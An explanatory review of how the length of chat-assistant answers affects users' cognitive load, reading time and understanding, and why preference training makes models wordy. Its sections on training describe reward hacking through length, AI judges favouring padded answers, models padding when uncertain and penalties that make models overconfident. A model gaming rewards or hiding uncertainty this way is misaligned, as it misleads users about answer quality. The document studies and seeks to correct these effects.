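# Response Length and User Cognitive Load in Conversational AI

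## What a long answer asks of its reader

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write more than a question needs. Excess length is the text beyond the shortest answer that would meet the request. Reading it takes time and adds to cognitive load, the demand that a task places on working memory, where people hold and combine small amounts of information. Psychologists have studied cognitive load since the 1980s, mostly to improve teaching, and researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI) now apply their ideas to conversations with AI.

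Suppose someone asks whether a wool jumper can go in the washing machine. Forty words are enough for a useful answer:

> Check the label first. If it allows machine washing, use the wool cycle at 30 degrees or below, with a detergent made for wool, and dry the jumper flat. If the label shows a hand-wash symbol, wash it by hand.

A 600-word answer might give the same advice along with an explanation of why wool shrinks, notes on merino and cashmere, a list of detergents, a way to rescue a shrunken jumper, advice about moths, and an offer to draw up a laundry schedule. All of this may be true, but the user still has to read it, or read enough to find the part about the label. Each extra claim is another thing to believe or check. If a note on cashmere in the sixth paragraph changes the temperature given in the second, the user has to remember the earlier temperature. The user must also decide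 whether to accept the offer at the end, ask something else or stop.

This work increases with the stakes. In *Precision Proactivity*, a study of financial professionals using a chat assistant, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that users must decide what to trust, connect it to what came before and maintain a coherent understanding of the task across turns.

### Cognitive load theory

The educational psychologist John Sweller and his collaborators built cognitive load theory on a contrast between working memory and long-term memory. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) sets out a recent version. Working memory can hold only a little new information, and only briefly. Those limits do not apply to knowledge a person has already organised in long-term memory, because it comes back as a single unit. A fluent reader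 takes in the word "interactivity" at a glance, while someone still learning the alphabet sees a row of separate shapes.

On this account, the load on working memory depends on how many items a person must consider together, which Chen and colleagues call element interactivity. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements takes a long time, but the load at any moment is low because a person can learn that Na stands for sodium without knowing that Cl stands for chlorine. Solving an equation requires considering many items together. To solve a/b = c for a, a student multiplies both sides by b, which gives ab/b = cb, and then cancels b on the left to reach a = cb. Chen and colleagues count the symbols, the operations and the relations between them, and find 28 interacting elements for a novice but 1 for an expert who remembers the whole procedure. They apply the same method to prose and count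 at least 16 interacting ideas in a single paragraph about Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition, for a reader new to the subject.

Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material relative to what the person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, and is avoidable. Chen and colleagues illustrate extraneous load with a geometry problem. When the solution steps are separate from the diagram, the student has to search for each angle and deal with about 8 elements. Writing the steps onto the diagram can reduce that number to 2. A chat answer that defines a term at the top and uses it three screens later probably makes a similar demand, since the reader must either remember the definition or scroll back to it.

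Surplus text can add extraneous load even when it is clear and correct. People learn less well when material includes information they do not need, because they process it anyway. Psychologists call this the redundancy effect. Chen and colleagues describe four experiments by Sweller and Chandler on people learning to use computer programs. The redundancy effects were large when the material had many interacting elements and absent when it had few. By that reasoning, the paragraph on moths wastes some of the jumper owner's time but does little harm to understanding. The same amount of padding in an explanation of how a variable-rate mortgage works could leave the reader understanding less.

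What counts as padding also depends on the reader. A definition that a first-time borrower needs is padding for an accountant. Similarly, a worked example spares a novice the trial and error of finding the solution, but someone who already knows the method gains nothing from it and may do worse with it than without it. This is called the expertise-reversal effect, and it is hard for a chat assistant to adjust for because it often has only a one-line question from which to judge what the reader knows.

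The theory does not precisely measure the load of any particular answer. Chen and colleagues say that their counts are estimates based on guesses about what the learner knows, and that most of the worked cases come from well-structured subjects like mathematics. It is also a theory of learning, and people often consult a chat assistant without wanting to learn anything. Outside learning, quantity alone can raise the load. Ayres, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* that recalling twelve random numbers takes more effort than recalling five, even though the numbers are unrelated.

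### Length, density and difficulty

Length is only one of the properties that make a text hard, so cognitive load doesn't simply rise with word count. Another is density, the amount of content packed into each word. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), a study of 84,000 conversations, estimates density by dividing the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives in an answer by the number of other words. Difficulty is distinct from both length and density because it depends on the reader as well as the text.

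A large experiment at Google shows that a longer text can be easier to understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemini model to rewrite 31 short passages in plainer language without losing any information. They then randomly assigned 4,563 people to read originals, rewrites or both, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. People who saw only the rewrites answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. On passages from biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

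The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, concerned a lung disease. The original passage has 90 words and the rewrite has 115. Much of the added length explains terms. The rewrite describes emphysema as a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs, and it explains fibrosis as scarring. A lay reader of the original has to know those meanings already or do without them. Guidroz and colleagues print two more of their most successful rewrites, and both are also longer than the originals. These examples show that cutting words can be the wrong remedy. They don't show that longer is usually better, because the three passages were chosen for their large gains and the experiment did not vary length on its own. A 40-word answer full of unfamiliar terms may be harder to read than an 80-word answer with an example.

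### Reading time

Reading time is easier to calculate than cognitive load. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks often give. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, the short answer about the jumper takes 10 seconds to read and the long one two and a half minutes. Twenty answers of the short length would take a little over 3 minutes, and twenty of the long length about 50 minutes.

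People read difficult texts more slowly. In one experiment that Brysbaert reviews, the rate was 262 words a minute for easy texts and 182 for difficult ones. The table below adds two faster rates, for skimming and scanning, from the reading researcher Ronald Carver.

| Way of reading | Words per minute | 40 words | 600 words | Twenty answers of 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult text | 182 | 13 s | 3 min 18 s | 66 min |
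| Average non-fiction | 238 | 10 s | 2 min 31 s | 50 min |
| Easy text | 262 | 9 s | 2 min 17 s | 46 min |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 5 s | 1 min 20 s | 27 min |
| Scanning for a word | 650 | 4 s | 55 s | 18 min |

The reading times in the first three rows are probably too low for ordinary life. Most participants in Brysbaert's studies were university students who knew somebody was timing them. In another study he reviews, students read a textbook chapter in 34 minutes in the laboratory, while those who took it home needed 69 minutes and understood it no better. The table also leaves out time spent checking the answer's claims.

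Few people read every word of a long chat answer, and skimming changes both the kind and the amount of burden on the reader. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, which presents a review by Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, there is no quick way to read faster without some loss of comprehension, though skimming can serve people who want only the gist. In a pilot study by Guidroz and colleagues, participants who were given long passages and allowed to look back at them seemed to stop reading for understanding and start searching for the answer.

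Searching works well enough for the jumper, because the owner knows roughly what to look for. It works badly when the reader has no reason to expect the important sentence, like the exception for cashmere. A skimmer gets through 600 words in less than a minute and a half, at some risk of missing that sentence. The 50 minutes is therefore best taken as the time needed to read everything at an average pace, and many users will spend less time but miss more.

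### Ways of measuring load

Researchers can't observe working memory filling up, so they measure it indirectly, most often by asking people. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, used ratings from 16 experiments, some in aircraft simulators, to produce the questionnaire HCI researchers now use most. People who have just finished a task rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration.

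The NASA-TLX is inexpensive and quick, and it measures effort that people notice. But researchers usually combine its six ratings into one score, and *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a warning from Kosch and colleagues that this total can hide changes in the individual ratings. For example, a longer answer might lower a user's frustration but increase time pressure, leaving the total unchanged. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, and found severe problems in how researchers apply measures of mental workload.

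A rating of effort is also a poor guide to understanding, because someone who has misunderstood a smooth explanation may honestly report that it was easy. Guidroz and colleagues cut the questionnaire down to one question, about how easy it was to answer the test items after reading the passage. Readers of the simplified passages rated the items easier to answer and felt more confident, even in several subjects where their scores improved only modestly.

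Researchers can measure cognitive load without self-report by giving readers a second task to do at the same time. *Emotional Well-Being, Cognitive Load and Academic Attainment* lists this among four main methods, with memory exercises and detecting a signal as typical tasks. A participant might press a key at every tone while reading a chat answer. Slower presses suggest that the reading leaves less spare capacity. The method can track changes in load, but it doesn't show whether the load came from a hard subject or a badly organised answer, and listening for tones distracts from reading.

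Physiological measures leave the reader's hands and attention free. Ayres and colleagues collected 33 experiments, averaging 29 participants each, in which every person did tasks of varying complexity. They asked how often each type of measure detected any difference in load between the tasks and, as a stricter standard, how often it detected at least as many differences as the participants' test scores did.

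| Type of measure | Times used | Registered some difference | Matched the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 32 | 94% | 78% |
| Eyes | 23 | 87% | 78% |
| Skin | 13 | 85% | 62% |
| Heart and lungs | 22 | 68% | 64% |
| Brain | 34 | 68% | 32% |

Self-report has faults, but it did at least as well as any of the instruments. Each instrument also responds to things other than load. Pupils widen in dim light, the heart speeds up with emotion or movement, talking disturbs breathing, and stress from any source makes the skin sweat. People blink more when they are tired and less when a task, such as reading, needs close visual attention. Very few of the experiments involved reading or writing, and in those that did, the heart measures showed no effect.

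The most useful instrument for studying long answers would separate intrinsic from extraneous load. In 2021, Ayres and colleagues knew of no physiological measure that could do this. *Prediction of intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load with oculometric and biometric indicators* (2025) reports some progress. A statistical model distinguished the two using pupil size and eye movements, while heart and skin readings added little. The study used mental arithmetic to create intrinsic load and a picture search to create extraneous load. It remains an open question whether the same signals would separate the load of a hard topic from that of a rambling answer.

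All of these methods need a willing participant, and most need a laboratory. Records of real conversations are far more plentiful, so some researchers estimate load from the transcript alone. Lepine and colleagues divided a company valuation into subtasks and had finance professionals correct the list. They scored each subtask on seven features, such as how much judgement it needs and how much it depends on other steps, and added the scores to estimate intrinsic load. For extraneous load, they used a map of financial concepts to measure how far each answer strayed from the subtasks the user had raised, and gave higher estimates to answers that strayed further.

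This method shows where in a conversation the trouble starts, and whether on the user's side or the assistant's, without interrupting hours of work with questionnaires. Lepine and colleagues state that the results are proxies. A transcript doesn't record what the user read, so a rambling paragraph counts the same whether the user studied it or scrolled past. The intrinsic score is assigned to the subtask, so it is the same for a beginner and a veteran, and expertise has to be analyzed separately. Applying the method to another profession would require a new list of subtasks and a new map.

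Wang and colleagues look for something simpler, the moments when users repeat themselves. Their program strips each prompt down to its content words and compares it with every earlier prompt in the conversation. The similarity score is the largest of three numbers:

- the similarity of the two prompts as strings of characters;
- the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two prompts together;
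- 0.85 times the share of the shorter prompt's words that also occur in the other.

A prompt counts as a repeat if it scores 0.72 or more against an earlier one. For example, if a user asks about washing a wool jumper in the machine at 40 degrees and later types "wool jumper 40 degrees", every word of the second prompt occurs in the first, and the score is 0.85. A separate classifier distinguishes messages in which users say the answer confused them from questions about the subject.

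These signs require no effort from participants, and researchers can collect them by the thousand. Wang and colleagues treat them as signs of difficulty and do not claim to measure load directly. A user may repeat a question because the answer was wrong or ignored half the request, and neither reason has much to do with working memory. The method also detects only difficulty that users react to in the conversation. It misses people who give up halfway through a long answer, or who misread it and carry on, because they don't repeat the prompt.

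## Why chat models write more than was asked

### The size of the excess

Measuring excess length requires deciding how short an answer could have been. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. They rewrote or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the baseline, or zero if it writes no more. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is "0". An answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure, the air pressure and a warning about impurities has 147 characters and scores 146.

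Sixty of the prompts, such as "42", a row of dots or "help", give a model almost nothing to work with, and their baseline is a short question or acknowledgement. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. Borisov and colleagues average the median scores for the three types of prompt.

They tested 76 models, counting some twice because those were run both with and without a reasoning mode. The average excess ranged from 23 to 1,427 characters. At about six characters a word, that is 4 to nearly 240 words, and the longest takes a minute to read at the average pace. The table shows some of the results, in characters beyond the baseline.

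| Model | Average | Unclear message | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The least wordy model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models). The same model could be brief on one type of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 typically wrote 9 extra characters when asked for a fact and 273 when the message was unclear. In reply to "42", Gemini 3 Flash covered Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and a character code before asking whether the user had a question in mind. Reasoning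 modes had no consistent effect. Switching one on halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Qwen-Plus. Borisov and colleagues conclude that wordiness results from training rather than capability, and that developers could change it.

These figures don't measure excess length in everyday use, because Borisov and colleagues chose prompts that suit a short answer. They also queried the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds in its chat product. No model in the table is newer than December 2025.

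### What the extra text contains

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025), a study of energy use, compared 12 models' answers to questions from five public collections with reference answers. On questions from Google searches, the reference answers averaged 27 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4o mini's averaged 142.

Two authors then marked up 500 answers passage by passage. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information about 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5%, and politeness or offers of further help 5%. The remaining 2% or so was repetition, the category the two annotators disagreed on most. In the long answer about the wool jumper, the advice on moths would count as additional information and the account of why wool shrinks as explanation.

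The share of irrelevant text is probably lower today, because much of it came from small, older models such as Microsoft's Phi-3, which often ran on for more than a thousand tokens. The position of the core answer has probably changed less. In about 19% of responses it did not come first, usually because the model opened with a pleasantry or some scene-setting. Cutting every response off after its opening lines would therefore remove some core answers entirely.

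Some of the extra information in chat models' answers goes against the user's explicit request. For *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) built 1,024 questions from textbooks. Each question asks for one kind of explanation where several are true, such as an economic explanation of the fall of Rome. On the simplest questions, most models covered more than 90% of the requested explanations, but only 31% to 53% of the explanations in the answers, depending on the model, had been requested. When Kim and Kim gave the models documents that supported only the requested explanation, the answers became 29.5% shorter and followed the documents more closely. They were little more selective, however, because the models fitted several kinds of explanation into fewer words. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with human annotators on 83% of individual decisions.

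### How training rewards length

Chat models get much of their style late in training, when developers train them on preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, which begins with raters comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Raters often find complex answers hard to assess, and length can look like thoroughness, so a longer answer may win even when a shorter one would serve better.

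Developers then train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters chose longer answers more often, scoring longer answers higher improves the fit, whatever the raters' reasons were.

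In an invented reward model, each extra word adds 0.002 points. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the longer one leads by 0.6 points, and the formula predicts that it will win about 65% of comparisons. The 600-word answer about the jumper leads the 40-word one by 1.12 points from length alone, enough to win 75% of the time if the two are otherwise equally good.

In the last step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A separate penalty usually keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

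Suppose the chat model writes four equally good answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the invented reward model scores them. After the adjustment their values are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training favours the two long answers and discourages the two short ones. The values would be the same if a word were worth 0.0002 points, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the number of points per word. When answers are equally good, a slight length bias therefore affects training as much as a large one. The bias has less effect when the answers differ in quality, because those differences then account for most of the spread in scores.

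According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues showed in 2023 that answers grew longer as this kind of training went on, through repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Much of the apparent improvement came from length. Some developers now replace the human raters with AI judges, or skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on pairs of compared answers, but Wang, Tian and colleagues report that models trained in these ways also learn to use length as a substitute for quality.

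AI judges had also become the usual way to rank models, which favored wordy models. AlpacaEval, one such benchmark, reports a model's win rate, or how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model. According to Borisov and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. They fitted a statistical model of the judge's preferences that included a term for length, then recalculated the win rate without that term. The new ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers.

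### Whether the bias persists

Developers have since tried to remove reward models' bias toward long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

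An older reward model picked concise correct answers no more often than chance, but picked padded correct ones at a high rate. Several newer reward models instead gave correct answers lower scores for padding, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

Current reward models can still make chat models wordier. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO, using a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

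The two results are compatible, because a maths problem with a padded solution is a narrow test. On open questions a chat model can add options, examples and caveats, and a reward model that gives padded maths solutions lower scores may still score those additions highly. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model's scores rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older reward model. Some of that correlation may be justified, since a fuller answer is sometimes better.

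The evidence on AI judges conflicts more sharply. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, instead built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge should call a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Five judges appear in both studies.

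| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Soumik's test isolates padding better, because the MT-Bench answers also differ in quality, which can hide a preference for padding. The correlations with length that Norman and colleagues found are also surprisingly small. When Soumik cut off 25 complete answers partway, each of the five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. If judges prefer complete answers, their preferences should correlate at least somewhat with length on ordinary answers, unless longer answers in MT-Bench are no more complete.

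Neither study is conclusive. Norman and colleagues restrict their finding to a single set of judging instructions. Soumik used only 50 padded pairs. Soumik also lists a preference for concise answers in every model among the paper's main claims, but the paper's own figures contradict this. In tests for *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, some judges strongly favoured a wordier version of the same answer. The bias now seems to depend on the judge, so it is probably safest for developers to test a judge on padded pairs before using it for training.

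Formatting may matter more than length. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. But two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

### Writing more when unsure

Length bias explains why training favours long answers in general, but it explains less well why a model answers one factual question concisely and rambles on the next. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Borisov and colleagues summarise, found that models often use more words than they need even when told to be concise. They called this verbosity compensation. On some tasks, GPT-4 did it in about half of its answers. The wordy answers were less accurate than the concise ones, often by a wide margin. They also tended to show signs of uncertainty such as high perplexity, meaning that the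 model assigned low probabilities to the words it was writing.

Chat models tend to write more when they are uncertain, a pattern called verbosity compensation. Outwardly, it resembles a student who has forgotten the date of a treaty and may write a paragraph about its causes instead. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and hard questions could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words.

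Uncertainty can't explain all of the extra length either. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models maths questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained on human preferences still wrote out long, needless calculations and sometimes introduced errors. GPT-4, as judge, tended to prefer the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right. A gap in knowledge also doesn't explain why a model would write an essay in reply to "42".

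Preference training may nevertheless strengthen verbosity compensation. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers and rescored them with five reward models. When the correct answer carried this phrase, the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. A brief admission of doubt therefore lowers an answer's score, and a chat model trained on such scores might score higher by writing more instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The effect on chat models is conjecture, because Fein and colleagues did not train one.

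### Corrections in training

Users can ask for brevity in a prompt, companies can build limits into a product, and developers can change what training rewards. The simplest change to training is to penalize length, so that an answer with reward R and ℓ tokens receives R − λℓ, where λ is the penalty per token.

Li and colleagues explain why subtracting a fixed penalty for each token can make answers worse. In a hypothetical example with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 0.001 per token, a good 1,000-token answer with a reward of 0.9 ends up with −0.1. A poor 100-token answer with a reward of 0.2 ends up with 0.1, so training moves the model towards the poor answer. A lower penalty would reverse the result in this example. In their experiments, however, every penalty they tried led to a rapid fall in length and a severe loss of quality, because a model can always increase its reward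 by writing less, without doing the task well.

Some developers penalize length only when the answer is correct. This works in mathematics but not in chat, where answers are better or worse by degrees. Others set a fixed limit during training, but a limit that is long enough for easy problems can be too short for hard ones. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a 4,000-token limit shortened solutions to competition maths problems by nearly three-quarters, but the score fell from 41.0 to 32.5.

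Their own method, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward where the others subtract from it. The adjusted reward is

R × 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers that the model has just written to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. With their chosen value of 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one of twice the average length keeps 60%. If the two invented answers above are the whole group, the average length is 550 tokens. The good answer now ends up with 0.56 and the poor one with 0.19. An answer that earns nothing for quality gets nothing for being short. And because the comparison is with other answers to the same prompt, a hard question can have long answers without a penalty for all of them.

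If the strength α is too large, training mostly shortens the answers and improves them little. Li and colleagues choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length still receives at least the group's average reward. They also discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward, because the model could learn only from differences in length. The table gives their results on chat benchmarks.

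| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

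With rescaling, Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto was 1,178 tokens, almost exactly its starting length, and the model scored higher than with ordinary training. AI judges produce these scores, but a bias towards long answers would have favoured ordinary training, so it can't explain why the shorter answers scored higher. Rescaling stopped answers from growing but did little to shorten them, so any excess length Qwen3-8B had at the start probably remained.

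Other corrections remove the effect of length from the reward model's scores without changing the training procedure. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity as it read padded and concise correct answers, then averaged the activity for each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction that corresponds to wordiness, and they removed the activity's component along that direction before the model produced its score. In the older reward model, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same operation reduced the newer models' penalty on padding, so it can reduce a bias either for or against length.

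Length is one of several surface features that may need correcting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a method that corrects for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type when the reward model scores a response.

### Moving the bias elsewhere

A training penalty that shortens answers can also make a model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B, using GRPO with a penalty subtracted from the reward, meant to shorten its answers. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The penalty was responsible, since training without it left accuracy and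 confidence where they had started.

Penalizing length can make a model's answers more confident, likely because caveats take up words and the penalty favors dropping them. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers without caveats, so training then raises the score through confidence instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success, because answers got shorter and accuracy didn't change.

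Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can't reveal a new bias that appears only in the different answers training produces. They prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or overshoots, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using the reward to select among a model's answers, and then measuring confidence and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) as well as length. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence this requires.

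One of those corrections estimates how scores rise with length across a whole pool of answers and subtracts that trend. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across the pool fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models now gave longer answers lower scores. For three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

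The loss of accuracy appeared in one small model trained with a subtracted penalty, the type that Li and colleagues also found harmful. Rescaling may avoid this loss, but its chat results are only benchmark scores and token counts, which don't show whether the model became more confident or less accurate on open factual questions.

### How far the taste for length is justified

A preference for length isn't always the mistake these corrections assume it is. Hu and colleagues (2024), again as described by Borisov and colleagues, split an answer's chance of winning a comparison into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does and which measures roughly how much the answer adds that the question didn't already make predictable. Longer answers won mainly because they had more information mass.

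If so, a reward that ignored length would lose useful information. The judges in Soumik's study were right to prefer a complete answer to one that stopped halfway. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested overcorrected for length, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a correct but padded one.

Extra information that the user didn't want is a weak justification for a longer answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all named Jupiter, then gave its diameter and compared it with other planets. The additions were true and informative, but the question needed only one word. Kim and Kim's textbook questions show the same problem on a larger scale, with answers full of correct explanations that the user had tried to exclude.

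Chat models write more than was asked partly because raters don't have to use the answers they judge. A rater comparing two answers about washing a wool jumper can credit the longer one for covering more of what somebody might want to know, without having to act on any of it. The same pressure applies to a reward model that learns from many raters, since an answer with something for everyone will do well on average. A paragraph on cashmere is padding for most owners of wool jumpers, but a few need it to avoid ruining theirs. A correction based on word count does not account for this difference between readers.

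## What longer answers do to effort, understanding and work

### Effort and the wish to stop

In *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how extra text affects people by randomly varying how much of it customer-service chatbots gave them. In a laboratory at Sun Yat-sen University in China, the researchers gave online shoppers a faulty digital recorder each and asked them to spend at least four minutes reporting the fault to a shop's chatbot. The analysis covers 142 people, most of them under 30.

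Each person used one of four chatbots with prewritten replies. Wu and colleagues varied the length of the replies and the amount of information in them, which they measured as the entropy of the nouns and verbs. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often, and low when it repeats a few. All four chatbots gave the customer the same outcome.

| Chatbot | Words in its replies | Information (bits) |
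|---|---|---|
| Long, high information | 2,004 | 7.3 |
| Long, low information | 1,822 | 6.8 |
| Short, high information | 1,212 | 7.1 |
| Short, low information | 493 | 6.1 |

Participants then rated the experience on seven-point scales. Long replies raised both their cognitive load and their intention to stop using such chatbots by about 1.2 points. High information raised load by 0.7 points and the intention to stop by 0.5. Cognitive load and "social fatigue", the feeling that a conversation is draining, accounted for most of the effect on that intention. The evidence for this last finding is weaker, because researchers can randomise the length of a reply but not how tired it makes somebody feel.

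The experiment doesn't cleanly separate length from information. The two high-information chatbots averaged 1,608 words and the two low-information ones 1,158, so length may explain part of the effect of information. The measure of load is also rather broad. Two of its four questions asked whether the replies were unclear and ineffective, and a customer annoyed by a rambling chatbot might well say yes to both without any strain on their working memory. Eye-tracking data gave the same overall pattern, but people look at more points on a screen when it shows more text. Longer text also takes more time to read. Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their experiment on error detection, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026).

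Still, random assignment makes this good evidence that longer replies feel like more work, at least to people who want a shop to deal with a broken recorder. Wu and colleagues later interviewed 24 of the participants who most wanted to stop. One complained that the replies contained unnecessary information and said, "I can't grasp the key content clearly".

Shorter text doesn't always save much reading time, because the remaining words may be harder. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human-written texts with a language model's rewrites of them. The rewrites were shorter, but their predicted reading time per word was higher, at 233.4 milliseconds compared with 229.9. The predicted total fell by only 1.5 seconds, from 117.1 to 115.6. However, these averages imply that the rewrites were only about 3% shorter. A cut from 600 words to 40 would save time even if each remaining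 word took twice as long to read.

### Confusion after a long explanation

An answer can be tiring to read and still be useful. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that answers had failed. They analysed logs from a GPT-4o mini tutor that students used for programming help in an undergraduate AI course in 2024 and 2025. A second AI model labelled 16,851 exchanges, and its labels for confusion and understanding agreed closely with those of two human coders on a sample.

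Sharmin and colleagues studied 1,718 moments when a student was still confused and had repeated a question, rephrased it or made the same mistake again. They compared the tutor's answer with the student's next message. The answers averaged 442 words. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the next message showed understanding and 10% higher odds that it showed renewed confusion.

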